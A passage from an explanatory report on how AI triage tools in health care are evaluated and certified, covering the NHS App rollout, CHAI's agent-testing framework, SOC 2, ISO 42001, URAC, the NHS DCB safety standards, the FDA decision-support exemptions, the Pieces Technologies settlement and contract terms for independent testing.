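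Duke could follow its patients in a similar way, but it would be harder. Cancer patients often go into hospital whatever a telephone agent does, so Duke would need to compare admissions with those before the rollout or at sites that do not have the agent yet. Its records may also miss visits that patients make to hospitals outside its system. A quicker check would be an error audit like the one suggested for Noora Health, in which nurses listen to a random sample of the calls that the agent did not pass on to them.

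### What the Oxford and RAND Europe evaluation can answer

RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes a rapid evaluation of AI triage that is already under way at the DECIDE centre, a partnership between the research institute RAND Europe and the University of Oxford. The evaluation concentrates on the patient's first contact with the health service, mostly in general practice. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, funds the work. The government behind that funder has committed itself to the NHS App tool, but the evaluators do not sell it, so their work is considerably more independent than a supplier's own pilot.

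The centre has six research questions. Some are descriptive, such as what people mean by AI triage, which suppliers are active and how services use and monitor the tools now. Others concern what good AI triage would look like to patients, staff and suppliers, and how to combine the tools that practices already use with the one in the NHS App without creating new risks. For example, if a practice's online form offers a patient an appointment but the app recommends self-care for the same symptoms, someone has to decide which advice takes precedence.

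Interviews and observation could answer much of this well before April 2028. They could show, for example, whether clinicians read the cases they approve, or whether patients who struggle with the app get through by phone instead, but not how many emergencies the tool misses. The published description does not mention linking triage advice to hospital records or deaths, and it gives no completion date.

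The sixth question may be the most important because it concerns what kind of monitoring could help a service decide whether to adopt, continue or discontinue AI triage. Ideally, the answer would include numerical limits. For example, the NHS could decide in advance to pause the expansion if avoidable emergency admissions after low-urgency advice exceeded a stated rate. Verily set such limits for its chatbot before testing it. NHS England's announcement contains none, so it is currently unclear what result would delay the national launch.

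### The case for going ahead

NHS England first justifies the triage tool by pointing to patients who cannot get through to their GP practice. Practices receive many of their calls at 8am, when people compete for the day's appointments. NHS England wants to direct each patient to the right care the first time, so that those who most need a GP can see one sooner. Ragu Rajan, a doctor at Wealden Ridge, says of the tool, "It hasn’t replaced our judgement – it’s given us back the time to use it." Health Secretary James Murray presents it as an alternative to phoning, and patients can still contact their practice in the traditional ways. The tool is part of a £10 billion technology programme from which NHS England expects £41 billion in benefits over ten years, but NHS England gives no separate figure for triage.

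Part of this argument is strong. A woman with chest pain who gives up after 40 minutes on hold has also missed urgent care, but under-triage rates don't count her. The fair comparison is therefore between the tool and the present system, including its queues and hurried receptionists. Online requests to English practices rose from 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, according to Alamoudi and colleagues, and staff or software must sort them. Waiting for perfect evidence would leave patients with a system whose safety is poorly measured.

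But the argument supports a gradual start much better than a fixed end date. Alamoudi and colleagues object that NHS England announced the national rollout before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of the tool's safety or fairness. Offering the tool to 200,000 people, with clinicians reviewing the advice and the phone lines still open, is a reasonable way to collect that evidence, provided that someone links the advice to patients' outcomes. NHS England has also promised the tool to every user by April 2028, which assumes that the evidence will be favourable.

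## Certification and third-party testing schemes

Few hospitals or general practices could follow thousands of patients after a software launch, or recruit five physicians to score 772 conversations as Verily did. Most rely on a certificate or a test someone else has run. The credentials triage vendors cite most often, such as SOC 2 and URAC accreditation, apply to the company rather than to the advice its software gives. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has published a method for testing the agents, but it does not define a passing score.

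### CHAI's framework for testing agents

CHAI released a best-practice guide and a testing framework for agentic AI on 29 July 2026. CHAI (2026) calls the guide "vendor-agnostic", but vendors had a large part in writing it. CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* names eight leaders, one from Duke and seven from companies such as Elsevier, Innovaccer and PointClickCare. The members CHAI thanks include hospital clinicians and an employee of Infinitus, the company with the unexplained 0% under-triage rate. Vendors know a lot about how agents fail, so it makes sense to involve them, but they also benefit from tests their products can pass.

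Some of the guide's advice suits triage well. A voice agent should always escalate a call when it detects a clinical red flag, and developers should not weaken this rule to improve other results, such as the number of completed calls. An identified person should approve an agent's output before it enters the health record. CHAI also advises using fixed, validated routines for tasks that do not need an agent, much as Noora Health did with its triage rules.

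The testing framework contains dozens of measures. Five of them bear directly on the claims that triage vendors make.

| Measure | What the evaluator reports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Triage appropriateness | Share of patients given the right urgency | Whether the errors were missed emergencies or false alarms |
| Completion within policy | Share of tasks finished correctly without breaking a rule on the way | Which rules count |
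| Escalation rate | Transfers to a human, split into required reviews, cautious transfers and rescues after a failure | Emergencies that the agent never transferred |
| Trace coverage | Share of sessions with a complete record, including tool calls, times and outputs | Whether the record includes the software version and what a reviewer saw |
| Consistency | How much the results vary between repeated runs | How much variation is acceptable |

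Splitting the escalation rate is a good idea because counting every transfer as a failure would reward an agent for failing to transfer emergencies. Repeated runs also matter, since one study in the framework found that an agent's success rate could differ by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run the researchers reported.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* provides reference values but tells organisations to set their own thresholds. Its only reference value for triage appropriateness comes from a study with 150 patients in each group, in which AI-assisted triage was right 89.3% of the time and traditional triage 74.7%. Two hospitals could therefore follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

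CHAI assigns the tests to developers and "implementers", the organisations that buy or deploy a system. It does not require an outside tester, though a hospital could hire one. HIT Consultant's *Turning Intent into Evidence* (2026) reports that CHAI's separate governance playbooks will serve as a baseline for partner platforms that help health systems assess vendors. Some hospitals first need to find out which agents they have. One health system told CHAI's group that staff had used approved low-code tools to build about three times as many agents as had passed formal review.

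CHAI says that "no accepted gold standard for agent evaluation exists", and its framework shows how thin the evidence is. CHAI could not verify the paper cited for a measure of planning efficiency and warns readers not to use the suggested threshold. The source cited for call abandonment is a study of online health services between 1999 and 2002 that does not measure abandonment. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* states that much of the research uses simulations or early prototypes, and that companies' internal safety tests are largely inaccessible. CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* marks the combinations of risk and agent activity for which it has no test yet.

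This candour makes the framework more useful to evaluators, but it also means a vendor's statement that it "follows the CHAI framework" is weak evidence. A buyer still needs to know which tests the vendor ran, on which version, and with what results.

### Credentials for companies

For a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over a period, usually three months to a year. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. An auditor might check that only authorised staff can open patient files and that someone approves each software change, but would not normally check whether a change made the triage advice worse, so a product that missed half of all heart attacks could still have a clean report. Even for security, the report does not replace a red-team test.

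ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certifiers check whether the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and follows its own procedures. The standard's controls include testing and event logging, but a company can omit a control if it justifies the omission. A certified company might follow a well-documented procedure for setting a limit on missed emergencies and still set a bad limit.

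URAC, a US accreditation organisation, has a programme for health contact centres that covers areas such as staff qualifications, clinical oversight and quality management. These are relevant to a nurse line, but they do not establish how accurate its software is. In December 2026, TriageLogic (2026) published a 17-point checklist for choosing a nurse triage service, which lists URAC accreditation and SOC 2 Type II under "independent validation". The company meets all 17 of its own standards and sensibly tells buyers to ask for evidence on each point, but none of the standards it describes sets a limit on missed emergencies.

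### The NHS safety case and the AI Airlock

Two NHS standards address harm more directly. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software in England, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Both manufacturers and deploying organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician, and keep a log of hazards. For example, the manufacturer of a triage app might list the hazard that the app sends a patient having a heart attack to a pharmacy. It would record possible causes, estimate likelihood and severity, describe the safeguards, and argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The deploying organisation would add local hazards, such as a queue that nobody reads overnight.

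This is a good way to think about safety, but both organisations assess themselves, and neither standard sets a maximum miss rate. If the manufacturer rates a missed heart attack as "very unlikely", the rating is only as reliable as the testing behind it. Publishing the safety case for the NHS App tool would let outsiders see which errors NHS England expects and who is supposed to catch them.

Triage software that counts as a medical device must also meet British device law. As in the EU, the law generally exempts only products in the lowest risk class from assessment by an outside body. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, also runs the AI Airlock, in which it works with selected developers on problems that existing rules handle poorly, such as fabricated text in language model output. A vendor's participation shows only that the regulator found its product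 useful for studying such a problem, and does not amount to approval.

### When the FDA reviews triage software

In the United States, many software products that count as medical devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The manufacturer usually has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA reviews evidence about the new product, but the amount of clinical testing varies, and the older product may have had little.

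US law exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA (2026) explained the four conditions in guidance it reissued on 29 January:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
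4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, so that the manufacturer does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition because its user is not a health professional. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers. But under those policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software, so a vendor without clearance is not necessarily breaking the law.

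Tools for nurses are harder to classify. A single set of vital signs generally counts as medical information, but continuous readings from a monitor count as a pattern, so a tool that analyzes them fails the first condition. The FDA also considers urgency. It does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from certain routine data, but it does intend to enforce them for one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. A triage tool that estimates whether a patient will need intensive care tonight resembles the second program.

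The 2026 guidance made this line less clear. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the FDA removed the third condition's explicit exclusion of time-critical decisions but kept examples in which software for such decisions is a device. The National Law Review suggests that some of the remaining language may be an oversight. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software in the same month.

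Under the fourth condition, a product may be exempt from FDA review if a nurse can check its advice. The exemption depends on what the manufacturer intends, and nobody has to measure what nurses do, so an exemption is not evidence that human oversight works. Doctors in the automation-bias trials were also free to reject ChatGPT's flawed advice, and their scores still fell sharply.

### The credentials against the four claims

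| Credential | Safe | Auditable | Secure | Human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Not examined | Covers security records, not whole triage decisions | Covers the controls in scope | Not examined |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Covers the process for managing risk | Covers the process for keeping event logs | Covers security as one of many AI risks | Covers who is responsible for oversight |
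| URAC contact centre accreditation | Covers staff and quality management | Covers the service's own records | Covers general privacy and security safeguards | Covers clinical oversight of the service |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Require a safety case that the organisations write themselves | Require a hazard log, not a log of decisions | Cover security failures that could harm patients | Count human review as a safeguard without measuring it |
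| FDA clearance | Covers evidence for the stated use | No standard log of decisions | Covers the cybersecurity of connected devices | Covers the intended user and instructions |
| FDA exemption | No FDA review | No FDA review | No FDA review | Depends on the manufacturer's intention |
| AI Airlock | Explores how to test a product, without approving it | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project |

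None of these credentials requires an outsider to reconstruct randomly chosen decisions or to plant errors among the cases that nurses review. A vendor could hold several without anyone having tested whether its audit log is complete or its reviewers are attentive.

### Who pays, what the public sees and what an update changes

| Credential | Assessor and payer | What the public can see | After a change of model |
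|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | The company pays an accounting firm | Usually nothing, though buyers can often read the report in confidence | The report still describes the earlier period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company pays a certification body | The certificate, not the audit report | The certificate continues if the company passes its regular audits |
| URAC | The company pays URAC | Accreditation status | The accreditation normally continues |
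| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The manufacturer and the NHS organisation assess themselves | Whatever they choose to release | Both must reassess the risks |
| FDA clearance | The manufacturer pays a fee to the FDA | The decision and usually a summary | A significant change needs a new clearance, unless it follows a plan the FDA has already authorised |
| AI Airlock | The regulator runs it, largely with public money | Reports on what the regulator learned | There is no certificate to keep |

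A company credential can outlast the software it appears to cover. TriageLogic's URAC accreditation runs until April 2029. OpenAI planned to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini after 16 months, so a triage company that used models with similar lifespans might replace them twice during one three-year accreditation.

The predetermined change control plans that the FDA authorises deal with this problem more directly. The manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If a change stays within the plan and passes the tests, the clearance still applies. Here, too, the manufacturer runs the tests, so the limits in the plan matter a great deal.

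### The argument over private assurance bodies

CHAI once planned to do more. 24x7's *Coalition for Health AI Unveils Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* reports that early plans included "assurance labs" to help clinical systems put a code of conduct for AI into practice. Such a lab could write many new emergency cases, keep them secret, and test 20 products on them. Without it, every hospital would have to write its own cases, and a small clinic would probably not try. A private lab could also retest a product within days of an update, while a regulator might take months.

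The main objection is that if vendors choose and pay the laboratories, a laboratory that fails many products will lose customers to a more lenient one. Large vendors may also shape the standards to suit their products or make compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Results from central testing may not apply to a particular hospital, especially for a tool such as TriageGO, whose developers fit the model separately to each site.

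Changing how auditors are chosen and paid can reduce the conflict of interest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with factories that had to commission pollution audits. The reformed system assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

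Triage vendors could likewise pay into a fund that assigns each product to a laboratory at random. Private testing would then be much more credible than when vendors shop for a laboratory. Hospitals would still need local checks, because a laboratory can't test how a hospital's nurses respond to the advice or whether its records reach the software correctly.

### Pieces Technologies and its advertised error rate

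Consumer protection law offers another check on vendors' claims. In 2024, the Texas attorney general challenged an error rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose product drafted clinical notes and summaries for hospital staff but did not triage patients. The advertised "severe hallucination rate" was below 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (Texas Attorney General, 2024) announced an agreement on 18 September that resolved allegations that Pieces had made false and misleading statements.

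The case did not establish the true error rate. The attorney general called the advertised figures "likely inaccurate", but no court ruled on them. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its error rate was accurate, according to Healthcare Dive, and the settlement involved no payment.

The advertised rate of severe hallucinations, below 1 in 100,000, would have been hard to prove. Even if reviewers found none, they would have had to check about 300,000 independent summaries to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the product had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of them would have contained a severe hallucination.

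The result also depends on what counts as severe. In a statement quoted by Alder in The HIPAA Journal, Pieces pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying such errors. That is a fair point, but also a reason to publish the definition next to the number. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, explain that the settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an auditor substantiate them. Under a similar rule, Infinitus would have to explain what counts as a missed emergency before advertising a 0% rate, or let an auditor check the figure.

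The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar action in 2025, though outside health care. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing. The commission's order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

### Contract terms for an independent test

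A hospital has the most power to demand evidence before it signs the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) offers sample contract clauses written jointly by people from hospitals, device manufacturers and other companies. The guide gives AI-driven triage as an example of a high-impact use and warns buyers not to rely on questionnaires and security certificates alone. Its clauses are a good starting point, but a hospital that wants to commission its own test would have to change several.

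The sample audit clause lets the hospital or its auditors check, with 30 days' notice, whether the vendor complies with the agreement. Such an audit is useful only if the agreement sets a meaningful standard. The sample performance clause guarantees a minimum "accuracy", which a triage system could meet by never flagging anyone if emergencies are rare. Separate limits on missed emergencies and false alarms would be much better.

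The hospital should have routine access to logs. The sample clauses provide system logs after an incident and for audits of how the vendor handles patient data, but a missed emergency that nobody notices will not be treated as an incident. The contract should instead let the hospital obtain the complete records of any contact within a day, so that it can reconstruct randomly chosen cases.

The clause on updates already requires a test environment where the hospital can try a new version before patients use it. The hospital should insist that this environment matches the live system. The hospital also needs explicit permission for red-team tests, because the sample licence forbids reverse engineering and any use beyond the agreed purpose. Another clause stops the vendor from using the hospital's data to improve its models. If the contract defines test cases as the hospital's data, that clause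 also stops the vendor from tuning its product to them.

Under the sample terms, the vendor gives 30 days' notice of planned updates, and the hospital can delay or reject a version that fails its checks. The contract should count any change that could alter the advice as an update. Thirty days is enough for a useful test if the test cases are ready. With 200 independent emergencies and a 5% limit, Verily's rule would allow at most three misses. A product with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 86% of the time.

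The terms on publishing test results need the biggest change. The sample confidentiality clause covers "security assessments, and performance benchmarks", with a suggested term of five years after the contract ends. It exempts safety reports to regulators but not warnings to other hospitals. A vendor could argue that it covers a test the hospital designed and paid for, although another clause gives the hospital ownership of the system's outputs and the insights derived from them.

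The contract should allow the hospital to publish its methods, the version tested, the number of cases and all the results. The vendor could have 30 days to correct factual errors and repair security flaws, but no right to block publication.
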